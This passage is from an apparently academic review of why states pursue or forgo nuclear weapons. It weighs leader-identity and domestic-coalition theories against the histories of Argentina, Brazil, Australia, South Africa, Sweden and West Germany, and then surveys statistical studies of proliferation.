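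Japan's decision is harder to explain by its leaders' ideas of the nation. Eisaku Satō, prime minister from 1964 to 1972, told President Johnson in January 1965 that he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. An earlier prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, had said that the constitution did not forbid them for defence. Japan also had reactors, a strong economy and a nuclear-armed neighbour. But it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Satō and ratified it in 1976.

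Hymans's scheme allows two replies. The first is that Satō was an oppositional subaltern, a frightened leader without full confidence in his country. Such a leader would be expected to seek American nuclear protection, and Satō asked for it and accepted Johnson's promise of it. But classifying him on that basis would mean inferring his beliefs from his actions, and only a score based on his speeches from before he took office would settle the question. The second reply is that Satō lacked control over nuclear policy. In a 2011 article on Japan, Hymans stressed how many ministries, power companies and local governments can block a change in that policy. This explains Japanese restraint better, and it also fits Gorton. However, it makes the leader's beliefs less important, because a country with enough such obstacles would refrain whoever was in charge.

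Critics also ask why nuclear policy does not swing more often, given how frequently leaders change. This is a serious problem only if oppositional nationalists are fairly common among leaders. If 30 capable countries each had ten leaders in fifty years and one leader in twenty were of this type, about 12 of the countries would have had at least one. If one in five were, about 27 would have. Ten countries have built the bomb, which is close to the first figure and far below the second. Four countries are too few to show how common the type is. A trait such as having been a rebel is much easier to count across the world.

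Hymans explains stability in two ways. First, governments find a decision to build hard to reverse, because leaders defend their past choices and the organisations that carry them out gain momentum. This explains why states continue a weapons programme, but not why others never start one. Second, most leaders take their idea of the nation from those already common in their society. This would make successive leaders alike, but it moves part of the explanation from the leader to the country.

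Hindsight may also have influenced the scores, because a researcher who already knows which leader chose the bomb decides which rival matters, which speeches count and when the decision happened. Moving the date can change the result. Hymans admits that his date for India's decision, 1998, is open to question, and many historians think Rajiv Gandhi ordered usable weapons in the late 1980s. Gandhi, Nehru's grandson, was probably not an oppositional nationalist.

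The published coding rules are a partial answer, since they limit how far a researcher can skew a score. Gorton's case is a better one, because he gave his Senate speech eleven years before he could act on it. But Hymans had already worked out most of the theory in his 2000 article on Australia, so the Australian chapter of his 2006 book is not an independent test. The theory also predicts a hasty decision with little calculation, whereas Gorton's officials carefully estimated the cost and time, and he spent three years trying to get his colleagues to approve a power station.

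## Comparative evidence: economic opening and domestic coalitions, with Argentina and Brazil

Hymans attributes Argentina's restraint to leaders who were proud of their country and had little fear of Brazil. The political scientist Etel Solingen focuses more on who keeps leaders in power than on what they believe. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), she observed that several states had changed their nuclear policies although the threats they faced had stayed much the same for thirty years. She concluded that the explanation must lie partly inside those states, in the groups that supported the government and how those groups wanted the economy to grow.

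### Who bears the cost of a bomb

Solingen sorts ruling coalitions into two types, though most governments mix the two. A liberalising coalition relies on exporters, large banks, firms that can survive without state protection, and the skilled workers they employ. Its leaders stay in office by delivering growth through trade, foreign loans and investment. An inward-looking coalition relies on state companies and their employees, firms that compete with imports, unskilled workers, and politicians who hand out state jobs, often together with a nationalist or religious movement. Its leaders promise self-sufficiency.

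A weapons programme does more harm to a liberalising coalition than to others, partly because of how foreigners may respond. Since the 1970s the United States and other suppliers have restricted technology, credit and trade for governments that refuse inspection of all their nuclear plants. A company that imports advanced computers has reason to care about its government's nuclear policy only when that policy endangers its supplies. At home, a programme enlarges the state, feeds inflation and strengthens the officials and state companies that reformers want to cut back. Liberalising leaders therefore see little value in keeping the nuclear option open, even apart from any foreign money they might get for giving it up.

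Inward-looking coalitions have less trade to lose by pursuing a nuclear programme. In lecture slides, Solingen argued that such programmes also suit these coalitions politically, because they support a large technical bureaucracy, escape normal budget control and supply material for nationalist myths. Those myths can rest on false achievements. In the early 1950s Juan Perón, Argentina's populist president, announced that his country had mastered nuclear fusion, relying on a false claim by the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter.

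Only part of this mechanism depends on detection. In the terms of the theory section's worked example, foreign penalties raise the loss from discovery, so they deter only a government that thinks others might find out. The damage at home raises the cost of building, which can make the bomb a bad investment even if it stays secret. How far an open economy would restrain a government that nobody was watching therefore depends on whether its leaders had foreign penalties or damage at home in mind.

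### Three limits and a starting date

Solingen calls her argument "a pattern, not an infallible rule". A government can open its markets and still reject other international obligations, as China did. The pattern also depends on a state's neighbours, because a liberalising government among inward-looking rivals has more to fear, and its opponents at home can use that fear against it. Israel's Labor party, for example, was readier than rival parties to discuss a regional ban on nuclear weapons, but could not safely disarm alone while Arab governments refused to recognise Israel. It is also easier to stop a programme than to surrender finished weapons. South Africa did surrender its weapons, but under a president who also wanted to end the country's economic isolation.

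The theory covers roughly the period since 1970, when the NPT came into force and nuclear ambitions began to carry serious economic penalties. It is not meant to explain the programmes of the first five nuclear powers or the start of Israel's. Restricting the period also makes comparison easier, since all the governments faced the same treaty and similar rules on nuclear trade.

These limits are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. In 1994 Solingen noted that India's Hindu nationalist party, the BJP, wanted to ban foreign loans, investment and imports and to build nuclear weapons. The BJP came to power in 1998 and tested within two months, much as she would have expected. But the BJP government kept opening the economy, and Nawaz Sharif, whom she had described as Pakistan's champion of free markets, ordered his own tests in the same month as India's. Solingen could reply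 that Sharif was responding to India and that Pakistan already had the components of a bomb. If so, the theory is little help in predicting what a government with a hostile neighbour and an advanced programme will do.

### East Asia and the Middle East

Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* compares states in East Asia and the Middle East. South Korea and Taiwan, whose economies depended on exports, gave up their weapons work, and Japan never started a programme. North Korea made self-reliance its official doctrine and built the bomb despite long-standing Chinese and Soviet protection. Iraq under Saddam Hussein, where the state produced over 80 per cent of national output, also pursued the bomb.

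President Anwar Sadat opened Egypt's economy in 1974, the same year that Egypt and Iran first proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Iran stopped promoting the zone after its 1979 revolution brought an inward-looking government to power. The Iranian example is less clear, because some analysts suspect that the shah, who had backed the zone, also wanted a bomb.

The regions differ in their alliances as well as their economies. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all relied on American protection, and in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Solingen accepts that they are easy cases for the view that alliances explain restraint. Argentina and Brazil are a harder test of that view. Neither had a nuclear guarantee that would have replaced a bomb, and for decades both rejected the NPT as a treaty that favoured the existing nuclear powers.

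### Two secret enrichment programmes

In 1967 the Latin American states negotiated the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Argentina and Brazil insisted on a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions" and added a provision that made it harder for the treaty to take effect. Argentina bought a German reactor that ran on natural uranium, while Brazil bought an American one that needed enriched fuel.

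Brazil's choice left it vulnerable to changes in American policy. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the United States withdrew its guarantee of fuel. In 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for reactors, an enrichment process and a reprocessing plant. The enrichment process never became competitive, and Jimmy Carter campaigned against the deal. In March 1978 Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which denied American nuclear fuel and technology to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear plants.

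Argentina's atomic energy commission began a secret enrichment project three months later at Pilcaniyeu, in the remote south. By February 1981 it had enriched one gram of uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through fine membranes. The government announced the plant in 1983, which surprised the CIA. In Brazil, President João Figueiredo approved a "parallel programme" in 1979, in which the army, navy and air force each tried a different enrichment method outside international inspection. The navy's centrifuges worked best. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, dates industrial-scale success to March 1982, which seems too early, since the Brazilians were still testing a chain of nine machines in 1985.

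Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at the Argentine commission, told a 2012 conference of former officials that the decision to enrich "was a consequence of Carter's policy". *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler) contains the participants' recollections. The dates support the claim about Argentina, although blaming Washington was convenient for the former officials. The claim is less well supported for Brazil, which had tried to buy German centrifuges as early as 1954.

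### Dams, engineers and generals

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil quarrelled more seriously over the Paraná river than over their nuclear programs. Brazil and Paraguay planned the Itaipu dam upstream of the site where Argentina wanted its own dam, and Argentina feared that Brazil would control the river. In October 1979 the three governments agreed on water levels.

Argentine and Brazilian nuclear engineers had kept talking through the dispute. In June 1974, weeks after India's explosion, the director of Argentina's Atucha power plant showed a Brazilian military delegation around and invited Brazilian technicians to learn whatever they wanted. President Ernesto Geisel of Brazil wrote on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled other matters, including Itaipu. Both countries resented American pressure, and a Brazilian diplomat, Luiz Augusto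 de Castro Neves, later said they had been "sitting side by side on the defendants' bench".

On 17 May 1980, during the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president in 45 years, the two countries' foreign ministers signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Both countries had military governments. The agreement covered exchanges of experts and joint research but did not include a promise to forgo nuclear weapons. Dunlap argues that neither side thought such a promise was necessary, although each was running a secret enrichment project and probably suspected the other of doing the same.

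The Falklands War of 1982 improved relations further. Brazil was officially neutral but helped the Argentine navy with logistics and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), an archival history of the two countries' mutual inspections, argues that the war shifted both armies' attention from each other to powers outside the continent.

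### From visits to inspections

Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. In May 1985, Argentine President Raúl Alfonsín's government proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants. Alfonsín wanted to reassure the rest of the world without joining the NPT.

Some distrust remained over the next few months. The Brazilian press reported that the army minister favoured developing a bomb, and the Argentine ambassador demanded a meeting. In October a Brazilian air force plane left its route to Chile and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. When Alfonsín met President José Sarney of Brazil in November, Sarney agreed only to a joint working group. In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that Cachimbo, an air base in the Amazon, had shafts for a nuclear test.

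Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to see the plant that worried Brazil. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, a collection of documents on these years, sets out what followed:

- In July 1987 Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu.
- That September, before Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín.
- In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó.
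- In November 1988 the two presidents visited Argentina's reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza.

These visits were gestures of trust and gave no measure of how much uranium a plant had produced. Sarney put off a formal system because the armed forces opposed it.

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989 and Fernando Collor president of Brazil in 1990. In September 1990 Collor went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime into a shaft, and then, at the United Nations, he renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. In November he and Menem agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material and on mutual inspections. According to MercoPress' *Argentina and Brazil celebrate 25th anniversary of accord which buried nuclear rivalry* (2016), they signed a treaty on 18 July 1991 that set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials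 (ABACC).

The technical experts had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert who took part, recalled that under this plan, if Argentine officials found uranium missing in Brazil, an accounting problem would become a quarrel between governments. The presidents instead created an independent agency, ABACC, with access to all the plants in both countries and inspectors trained by the national commissions. ABACC also acts as an intermediary between the two countries and the IAEA, whose inspectors Brazilian officials suspected of industrial espionage. The IAEA doubted ABACC's technical ability and took about three years to accept it. Under a further agreement of December 1991, both agencies apply safeguards. ABACC now carries out more than a hundred inspections a year at 75 facilities, including those of Brazil's naval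 propulsion programme.

Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then both had already accepted the treaty's main obligations.

### Did either state decide to build a bomb?

An older school of historians holds that Argentina and Brazil feared each other's nuclear programmes and were entering an arms race when diplomacy stopped them. Revisionists reply that neither country was close to building a weapon and that both sought uranium enrichment because they resented American controls. Dunlap largely agrees with the revisionists.

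The revisionist case is strong for Argentina. Hymans reaches a similar view, as do Monteiro and Debs. In 1974 Luis Garasino, an Argentine military affairs journalist, reported that Argentina and Brazil could both in theory build a bomb, but that neither had made the political decision to do so because it would upset the balance between them. The engineers at Pilcaniyeu planned to make low-enriched fuel for power reactors. The government ran the plant in secret for about five years and could have used it for a weapons programme, but is not known to have done so.

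Brazil is a more doubtful case. The shafts at Cachimbo show that part of the armed forces was preparing for an explosion. In 1985 a former military minister told a newspaper that Brazil would have its first bomb in 1990. Solingen writes that sections of the military kept working on weapons applications after the 1988 constitution tried to put all nuclear work under democratic control. However, other parts of the government publicly opposed a bomb after the army minister's remarks in 1985, and no known document records a president's order to build one.

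Both governments could also truthfully say that they had not decided to build a weapon while claiming the right to a peaceful nuclear explosion, which would have taught them most of what a bomb requires. India had done this. The 1991 agreement closed the loophole by stating that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear device from a weapon.

Public exposure probably mattered more in Brazil than in Argentina. Argentina did not build a bomb while its enrichment plant was secret. The Brazilian press exposed the Cachimbo test site before the armed forces had anything to test there, so nobody can tell what they would have done without the publicity.

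### Cooperation before the liberalisers

The order of events does not fit Solingen's theory well. Menem and Collor were the first presidents of the period to commit fully to open markets, but by the time they took office, Argentina and Brazil had already settled the dam dispute, signed a nuclear accord and exchanged visits to secret plants. The table compares economic and nuclear policy under successive governments. Its 1950s entries carry less weight because they predate the period the theory covers.

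| Government | Economic policy | Nuclear policy | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getúlio Vargas, Brazil, 1951–54 | Restricted foreign investment | Demanded nuclear technology in return for uranium and thorium | Yes |
| João Café Filho, Brazil, 1954–55 | Courted foreign investors | Dismissed the admiral who had tried to buy centrifuges | Yes |
| Jorge Videla, Argentina, 1976–81 | Liberal economy minister, large state sector | Began secret enrichment; signed the 1980 accord | Partly |
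| Figueiredo, Brazil, 1979–85 | Foreign loans and exports, protected industry | Began the parallel programme; signed the 1980 accord | Partly |
| Alfonsín, Argentina, 1983–89 | Rejected orthodox reform but cooperated with creditors | Proposed inspections; opened Pilcaniyeu | Partly |
| Sarney, Brazil, 1985–90 | Nationalist; suspended debt payments in 1987 | Exchanged visits; put off inspections | Visits no, delay yes |
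| Menem and Collor, from 1989 and 1990 | Opened markets and sold state companies | Accepted inspections and renounced all nuclear explosives | Yes |

Solingen answers that the military governments were hybrids. They protected domestic industry but also depended on foreign loans, investment and export markets, and the economists and bankers around them resisted any policy that would bring penalties. In her account, this is why the governments refused to join the NPT but did not build a bomb. The explanation is plausible, but calling a government a hybrid can explain almost any mixed policy, so the military years provide little support for the theory.

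Disputes within those governments are better evidence. José Martínez de Hoz, Videla's economy minister, attacked the cost of the Argentine nuclear programme and encouraged Videla to improve relations with Brazil. The navy had sheltered the programme since the 1950s and protected it from him, and the enrichment project began while he was in office. The two sides took the positions Solingen would expect, although the liberalisers lost on enrichment.

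Sarney's visit to Pilcaniyeu is harder to explain by economic opening, because he made it in the year Brazil stopped paying its foreign debt, when his economic policy was at its most defiant. Pereira (2017) divides the cooperation into a phase led by soldiers until 1982, a transition, and a mainly civilian phase from 1988. On that account, the return to civilian rule explains much of the cooperation. Solingen objects that democracy cannot be the general cause, because generals signed the 1980 accord while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to disarm. But democracy may still have mattered in Brazil, where the armed forces were the main obstacle to inspections and Collor, unlike Sarney, had been directly elected.

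The end of the river dispute, a shared resentment of Washington and the Falklands War account for most of the thaw between Argentina and Brazil. Economic opening is a better explanation for the last step, when governments that wanted foreign capital turned visits into binding inspections and gave up the right to any nuclear explosion. But lack of money may have mattered as much as ideology even then. Both countries had spent billions of dollars on nuclear projects in the 1970s and could no longer afford them after the debt crisis, so a bankrupt government that disliked free markets might have cut them too.

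### Openness or dependence on the United States?

South Korea and Taiwan were open to trade, but they also depended on the United States, which could ruin them. Perhaps openness has no effect of its own, and states give up nuclear work only when Washington has enough leverage to insist. Solingen replies that American pressure has often failed, so its successes need explaining. She argues that leaders who had staked their position on export growth were the most likely to give way. Japan is better evidence for her argument than South Korea or Taiwan, because it gave up the nuclear option in the 1970s even though officials in the Nixon administration hinted that they could tolerate a Japanese bomb.

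American pressure on Argentina and Brazil was strongest between 1974 and 1980. Brazil lost its fuel guarantee and faced a campaign against its German contract, and both countries came under the 1978 law. They responded by starting secret enrichment and drawing closer to each other. If leverage alone explained restraint, these years should have produced concessions. Sanctions gave both governments a reason to build the plants that a weapons programme would need. They may also have discouraged the two governments from starting such a programme, which Miller would say is the main way sanctions work.

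The dependence explanation fits better after 1989. Menem sent ships to the Gulf War, withdrew Argentina from the Non-Aligned Movement and accepted controls on missile exports, so his nuclear policy was part of a wider effort to please Washington. His government also wanted loans and investment, so openness and dependence are nearly impossible to separate in his case.

Brazil makes it slightly easier to separate the influence of domestic coalitions from that of foreign creditors. Itamar Franco, who replaced Collor in 1992, courted nationalists and the armed forces and criticised international lenders. Yet in late 1993 the lower house of congress approved the inspection arrangements under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. Solingen can fairly cite those ministries as the domestic allies her theory requires. They had good reason to worry about foreign creditors, but they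 won the vote under a president who was trying to keep his distance from those creditors.

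## Comparative evidence: scientists and atomic agencies as advocates and as brakes

The Argentine and Brazilian ministries that argued for inspections faced opponents who knew far more about nuclear technology. In most technically capable states, ministers relied on an atomic agency to tell them whether a bomb was possible, how long it would take and what it would cost, and few could check the answers.

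Agencies' interests also gave their experts reasons both to push governments towards the bomb and to hold them back. Agencies wanted money and staff, and the prospect of a weapon was one argument for both. But an agency that depended on building power reactors often needed foreign fuel and equipment, and it could lose its suppliers if the state pursued a weapons programme.

### Bhabha's prices

Lavoy, in *Nuclear Proliferation over the Next Decade* (2006), calls advocates of the bomb "nuclear mythmakers". By a myth he means a belief, true or not, about what the bomb would do for a country's security or influence. A state is likely to seek nuclear weapons when members of its elite stress its insecurity or low standing, present the bomb as the best remedy and argue that the country can afford and build it. They must also tie these claims to existing values and priorities and persuade the country's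 leaders. Rivals can spread the opposite belief, that a bomb would make the country less safe, and if they succeed the government holds back. Lavoy considers a serious threat necessary for a programme, but not sufficient.

His best example is Homi Bhabha, the chief advocate of an Indian bomb. From 1959 Bhabha told audiences that India could explode a device within 18 months of a decision. A week after China's test in October 1964, he claimed that a 10-kiloton device would cost only $368,000 and a two-megaton bomb $630,000. Prime Minister Shastri's other advisers and American experts estimated costs about ten times higher. Many politicians still believed Bhabha's numbers, and by early 1965 Shastri had let him begin design work.

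Lavoy's thesis is better at explaining such decisions than at predicting them. Most countries have advocates on both sides, and it is easy to identify the more persuasive myth once one side has won. The thesis is most useful where an expert's claims demonstrably reached the leader and the leader then changed course, as Shastri did.

### Baxter and the Australian commission

Philip Baxter was unusually well qualified to tell Australian ministers what a bomb required. As a chemical engineer in Britain, he had supplied the wartime bomb project with uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. He then worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Americans enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He moved to Sydney in 1950 and led the Australian Atomic Energy Commission from the mid-1950s until 1972. According to *Sir Philip Baxter 1905-1989*, Angyal's memoir for the Australian Academy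 of Science, he insisted that the commission's decisions be unanimous because he did not want dissent on record. Ministers therefore heard only one opinion from the body best placed to advise them.

The commission's research establishment had about 1,300 staff at its peak in 1967–68. In 1966 it had abandoned its own reactor design, which could not compete with foreign ones, so a national power station would have given it a new purpose. Gissing writes in *Sir John Philip Baxter (1905–1989)* that Baxter wanted Australia to be able to build its own deterrent. He argued for a reactor that used natural uranium because enriched fuel from abroad would bring foreign inspection. During the same period he represented Australia on the board of the IAEA, which carried out inspections, and chaired the board in 1969–70.

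Baxter also kept the commission's enrichment research secret because he feared headlines linking it to weapons. *Flirting with the atomic bomb*, Green's review of Alice Cawte's history of the Australian programme, puts the period of secrecy at two years. Green also reports that in 1965 the government asked the commission to help estimate the cost of a weapons programme. This gave the commission a role in costing a project from which it stood to gain.

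A review of the documents edited by Reynolds and Lee concludes that Baxter and the physicist Ernest Titterton manipulated ignorant ministers. Lachlan Clohesy and Deery, in *The Prime Minister and the Bomb*, give the two men a smaller role, arguing that John Gorton's plans got as far as they did because scientists, Baxter above all, and discontented members of his party urged him on. Their account fits the order of events better, since Gorton had called for Australian nuclear weapons in 1957, long before he could act on Baxter's advice. Ministers could also get a second opinion from the external affairs department, which opposed the project.

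Baxter may have helped to stop the reactor. In July 1971 Maurice Timbs, a fellow commissioner, had lunch with a foreign ministry official, Cumes, who kept a secret note of the conversation (Cumes, 1971, *Record by Cumes of Conversation with Timbs*). Cumes recorded that Timbs accused Baxter of arranging the tenders so that the British bid would win. Timbs claimed that he had told the minister, and that this was why the government put off the project for a year. Timbs was not neutral, since at the same lunch he discussed who should replace Baxter, and Angyal attributes the delay to cost. But if Timbs was right about the tenders, Baxter favoured a reactor that at least one of the commission's scientists thought hopeless for making weapons plutonium. That would suggest a nuclear industry mattered more to him than a bomb.

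### South Africa's Atomic Energy Board

Baxter had to compete with the treasury and the diplomats, but the South African board could reach its head of government more directly. Peter Liberman's *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001) emphasises the access that the board and its president, Ampie Roux, had to Prime Minister John Vorster. The board had developed the enrichment process and was studying nuclear explosives, so Vorster depended on the same people for the technology and for advice on whether to use it.

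The timing supports Liberman's emphasis on the board. South Africa approved research into peaceful nuclear explosions three years before the coup in Portugal, so that first step is easier to explain by scientists looking for a use for their new technology than by a military threat. The threat explains Vorster's 1978 weapons strategy much better. Lavoy cites Stephen Burgess for a similar point, that South Africans came to believe the bomb was feasible and needed at about the same time.

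Lavoy names Waldo Stumpf as the head of the nuclear establishment who spread these beliefs alongside Vorster, but Roux fits that description much better. Stumpf led the organisation only after Vorster's time and is better known for helping to dismantle the weapons.

In 1979 the South African government gave the job of building nuclear weapons to Armscor. The Atomic Energy Board, which became the Atomic Energy Corporation, kept the enrichment work and had civilian business to protect. When its officials pressed in November 1989 for South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they also stood to gain from renewed nuclear trade. F. W. de Klerk had already ordered his review of the weapons programme, so the agency that had helped to start the programme supported ending it only once the president was moving in that direction.

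### Argentina's commission and the wish for independence

Naval officers ran Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission from 1952 to 1983, through changes of president and constitution. Like Baxter, the commission preferred natural uranium, opposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and hid its enrichment work. Baxter was also interested in the bomb, but according to the revisionist account, the Argentine commission mainly wanted a nuclear industry that no foreign government could shut down.

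Building a bomb would have endangered Argentina's civilian nuclear industry. The country's atomic energy commission bought its power reactors from West Germany and Canada and a heavy-water plant from Switzerland, and it could have lost all three suppliers if its programme had become openly military. Weapons work would also have given the army and air force a claim on a programme that the navy controlled. These interests probably made the commission less keen on weapons. However, no Argentine president is known to have ordered a bomb, so the commission's leaders apparently never had to choose whether to obey such an order.

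### Sweden's institute and its civilian partner

Under a 1949 agreement, Sweden's National Defence Research Institute took responsibility for weapons research, while AB Atomenergi was to provide the plutonium from its civilian programme. The arrangement saved money but left the institute dependent on a partner whose main job was to produce electricity.

Sweden's civilian and weapons aims diverged once cheap American fuel made light-water reactors more economical. A planned heavy-water factory at Ljungaverk in northern Sweden was never built, and the Marviken reactor never went into service. Jonter (2020) traces Sweden's decision not to build the bomb to the original choice to combine the two programmes, which made the work slow and complicated and left Sweden reliant on American technology.

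The company damaged the weapons plan by pursuing its commercial interests. The cheaper reactors left the institute without a good source of plutonium, whether or not the company's engineers objected to the bomb. The institute could have asked parliament for a reactor of its own, but that would have required a public decision to seek weapons, which the government was trying to avoid.

Tage Erlander, the prime minister, was also harder to mislead than most leaders because he knew some physics. According to Jonter's article in Physics Today, he read scientific papers, took advice on nuclear matters from the physicist Torsten Gustafson, an old college friend, and talked to the Nobel laureates Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett. The institute had reported in 1948 that Sweden's prospects of building a bomb were good, but Erlander did not have to rely on the institute alone to decide whether a bomb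 was worth having.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

The best-known refusal by scientists took place in West Germany. In early 1957 the government wanted to equip its new army with tactical nuclear weapons. A group of nuclear physicists privately tried to dissuade Franz Josef Strauss, the defence minister. According to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, they considered that they had failed when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly played down the danger of the weapons on 5 April.

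A week later 18 scientists published a declaration. They included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered nuclear fission together, as well as Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the main author. In the text, given in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they explained that a tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They urged West Germany to renounce nuclear weapons of every kind and declared that they would not help to make, test or use them. They also promised to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy. The Spectator (1957) noted that they accepted the deterrent effect of American weapons.

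The declaration dominated the front pages and alarmed Adenauer, who faced an election that September. He met some of the critics, agreed on a joint statement and promised to acquire no nuclear weapons for some months. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, points out that no decision was due then anyway. Adenauer soon pressed Washington for nuclear weapons again, won the election, and went ahead with both the American arrangement and the secret talks with France and Italy.

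*Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release from the German Physical Society (DPG) for the declaration's fiftieth anniversary, credits the debate that the declaration set off with doing much to stop West Germany from becoming a nuclear power. Lorenz considers such claims clearly exaggerated, and the order of events supports him. The declaration influenced the opposition parties, which put the renunciation of nuclear weapons into their election programmes, but those parties lost the election.

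The West German physicists' refusal to work on weapons could not have stopped the policy they were protesting against, because Adenauer's army was to receive American warheads and did not need German scientists to design any. Only the joint project with France and Italy might have needed them, though France already had its own weapons programme. De Gaulle cancelled that project before Bonn learned how many German physicists would take part.

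The signatories also had professional reasons to keep their field away from weapons. Many wanted public money for reactor research, and Lorenz argues that this interest accompanied their moral concern. In 1952 one of them, Otto Haxel, had described every uranium power station as inevitably a factory for nuclear explosives and predicted that no government would leave the plutonium unused in a crisis. The declaration did not mention this danger. Hans Jensen, a physicist in Heidelberg, refused to sign because he thought scientists understood too little about politics.

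The group did not act together in the same way again. Weizsäcker tried to organise further joint statements in 1958 and 1961, and Born wanted the eighteen to join the mass campaign against nuclear weapons. Each attempt failed, partly because Hahn and others feared that the public would associate them with the political left.

### Scientists whom governments mismanage

Scientists can also hold back a programme without intending to. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans argues that building a bomb depends on thousands of specialists who solve problems on their own initiative and admit failures. They work well where institutions protect their professional independence. Where a ruler can interfere at will, officials set impossible deadlines, promote loyal people over competent ones and punish bad news, so the specialists become demoralised or hide their mistakes.

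By Hymans's count, successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those that began later took about seventeen. He attributes the difference mainly to the kind of state that sought the bomb later. Supply-side controls also grew stronger after 1970, so export restrictions may explain part of the delay. Hymans answers that badly managed programmes wasted even the equipment they obtained.

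Iraq is one of Hymans's main examples. Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, refused to work on a weapon and spent more than a decade in prison. His colleague Jafar Dhia Jafar protested at his arrest, was detained in turn, and then agreed to lead the enrichment programme. Saddam Hussein could force Jafar to work, but Hymans argues that running the programme by coercion helps explain why Iraq had no bomb after a decade of work.

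A government that fails in this way still wants the weapon, so its failure is not restraint, but it does give outsiders more time to discover the programme and stop it. Hymans's theory explains why many leaders who try to build a bomb do badly, which complements his earlier theory of why few leaders try.

### How often refusal changed a decision

The table adds India to the five cases because Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, provides the clearest successful refusal.

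| Experts | What they wanted | Policy when they acted | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen Eighteen | No German nuclear weapons | Government sought access to them | Promise to wait some months |
| Philip Baxter, Australia | Reactors and the option of a bomb | Gorton already in favour | Helped turn an interest into a project |
| Atomic Energy Board, South Africa | Work on explosives; later, treaty membership | No weapons decision in 1971; review under way in 1989 | Probably large at the start, small at the end |
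| Atomic energy commission, Argentina | An independent nuclear industry | No order to build a bomb | None that historians can show |
| AB Atomenergi, Sweden | Affordable nuclear power | Decision postponed | Removed the planned source of plutonium |
| Vikram Sarabhai, India | No nuclear explosives | Design work permitted | Stopped the work for several years |

Only Sarabhai's refusal clearly stopped work that a government had allowed, and India resumed it after his death. He succeeded because he ran the agency and the government was not yet firmly committed to a bomb. The Göttingen physicists were more famous but had no control over policy, so Adenauer could wait for the excitement to pass. AB Atomenergi had a large effect without refusing anything. In South Africa, the experts' support for disarmament followed a change of president.

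Experts who wanted a bomb had an easier task than those who refused to work on one. A single adviser whom the leader trusts can start a programme, but a refusal works only if the government cannot find enough other people to do the work. The count may understate refusal, because scientists who quietly steered their laboratories towards civilian work would have left little trace in the archives. It also excludes scientists who informed on a programme, as the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute did. He did more to end his country's programme than the Göttingen physicists did to change theirs, but he needed the United States to act on his information.

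## Statistical studies of which states seek nuclear weapons

Comparing four countries' leaders or six groups of scientists can show that a factor mattered in one place, but not how often it matters. To measure that, political scientists have built data sets covering nearly every country, most of which never took an interest in nuclear weapons. Meyer published the first such statistical model in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984). He concluded that political and military motives, not technical capability alone, explain which states built nuclear weapons.

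### How the studies work

Most of these studies treat one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1975, as a single observation. Researchers record whether the country explored, pursued or possessed nuclear weapons that year, or did none of these. They also record factors that might explain its behaviour, including wars and rivalries, income per head, an alliance with a nuclear power, trade as a share of the economy, and how democratic the government was.

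A statistical model then estimates which of these characteristics go with interest in the bomb. A hazard model estimates the chance that a country that has not yet started will start this year. A logit model estimates the chance p that a country is pursuing the bomb in a given year:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic of the country, and the computer sets each weight b to fit the historical record. Raising x by one multiplies the odds of pursuit by e^b, so a weight of 2 multiplies them by about seven and a weight of −2 divides them by about seven.

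### What the main studies found

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, coded three stages on the way to a weapon and used both hazard models and a version of the logit model. They found that proliferation was strongly associated with a country's level of economic development, the threats it faced, the lack of a security guarantee from a great power, and low integration into the world economy. The last three match the explanations that stress security, alliances and open trade.

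Jo and Gartzke (2007) examined separately which states had nuclear weapons programmes and which had the weapons themselves. Security threats helped to predict both. Technical capacity also helped to predict programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped to predict weapons. NPT members were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke did not find that the treaty had deterred proliferation worldwide.

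In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) tested whether a stronger state's promise of protection makes an ally less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They combined a large sample with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and found that guarantees significantly reduce proliferation. Gerzhoy's count of American clients cannot be used to test this because it includes no unprotected states for comparison.

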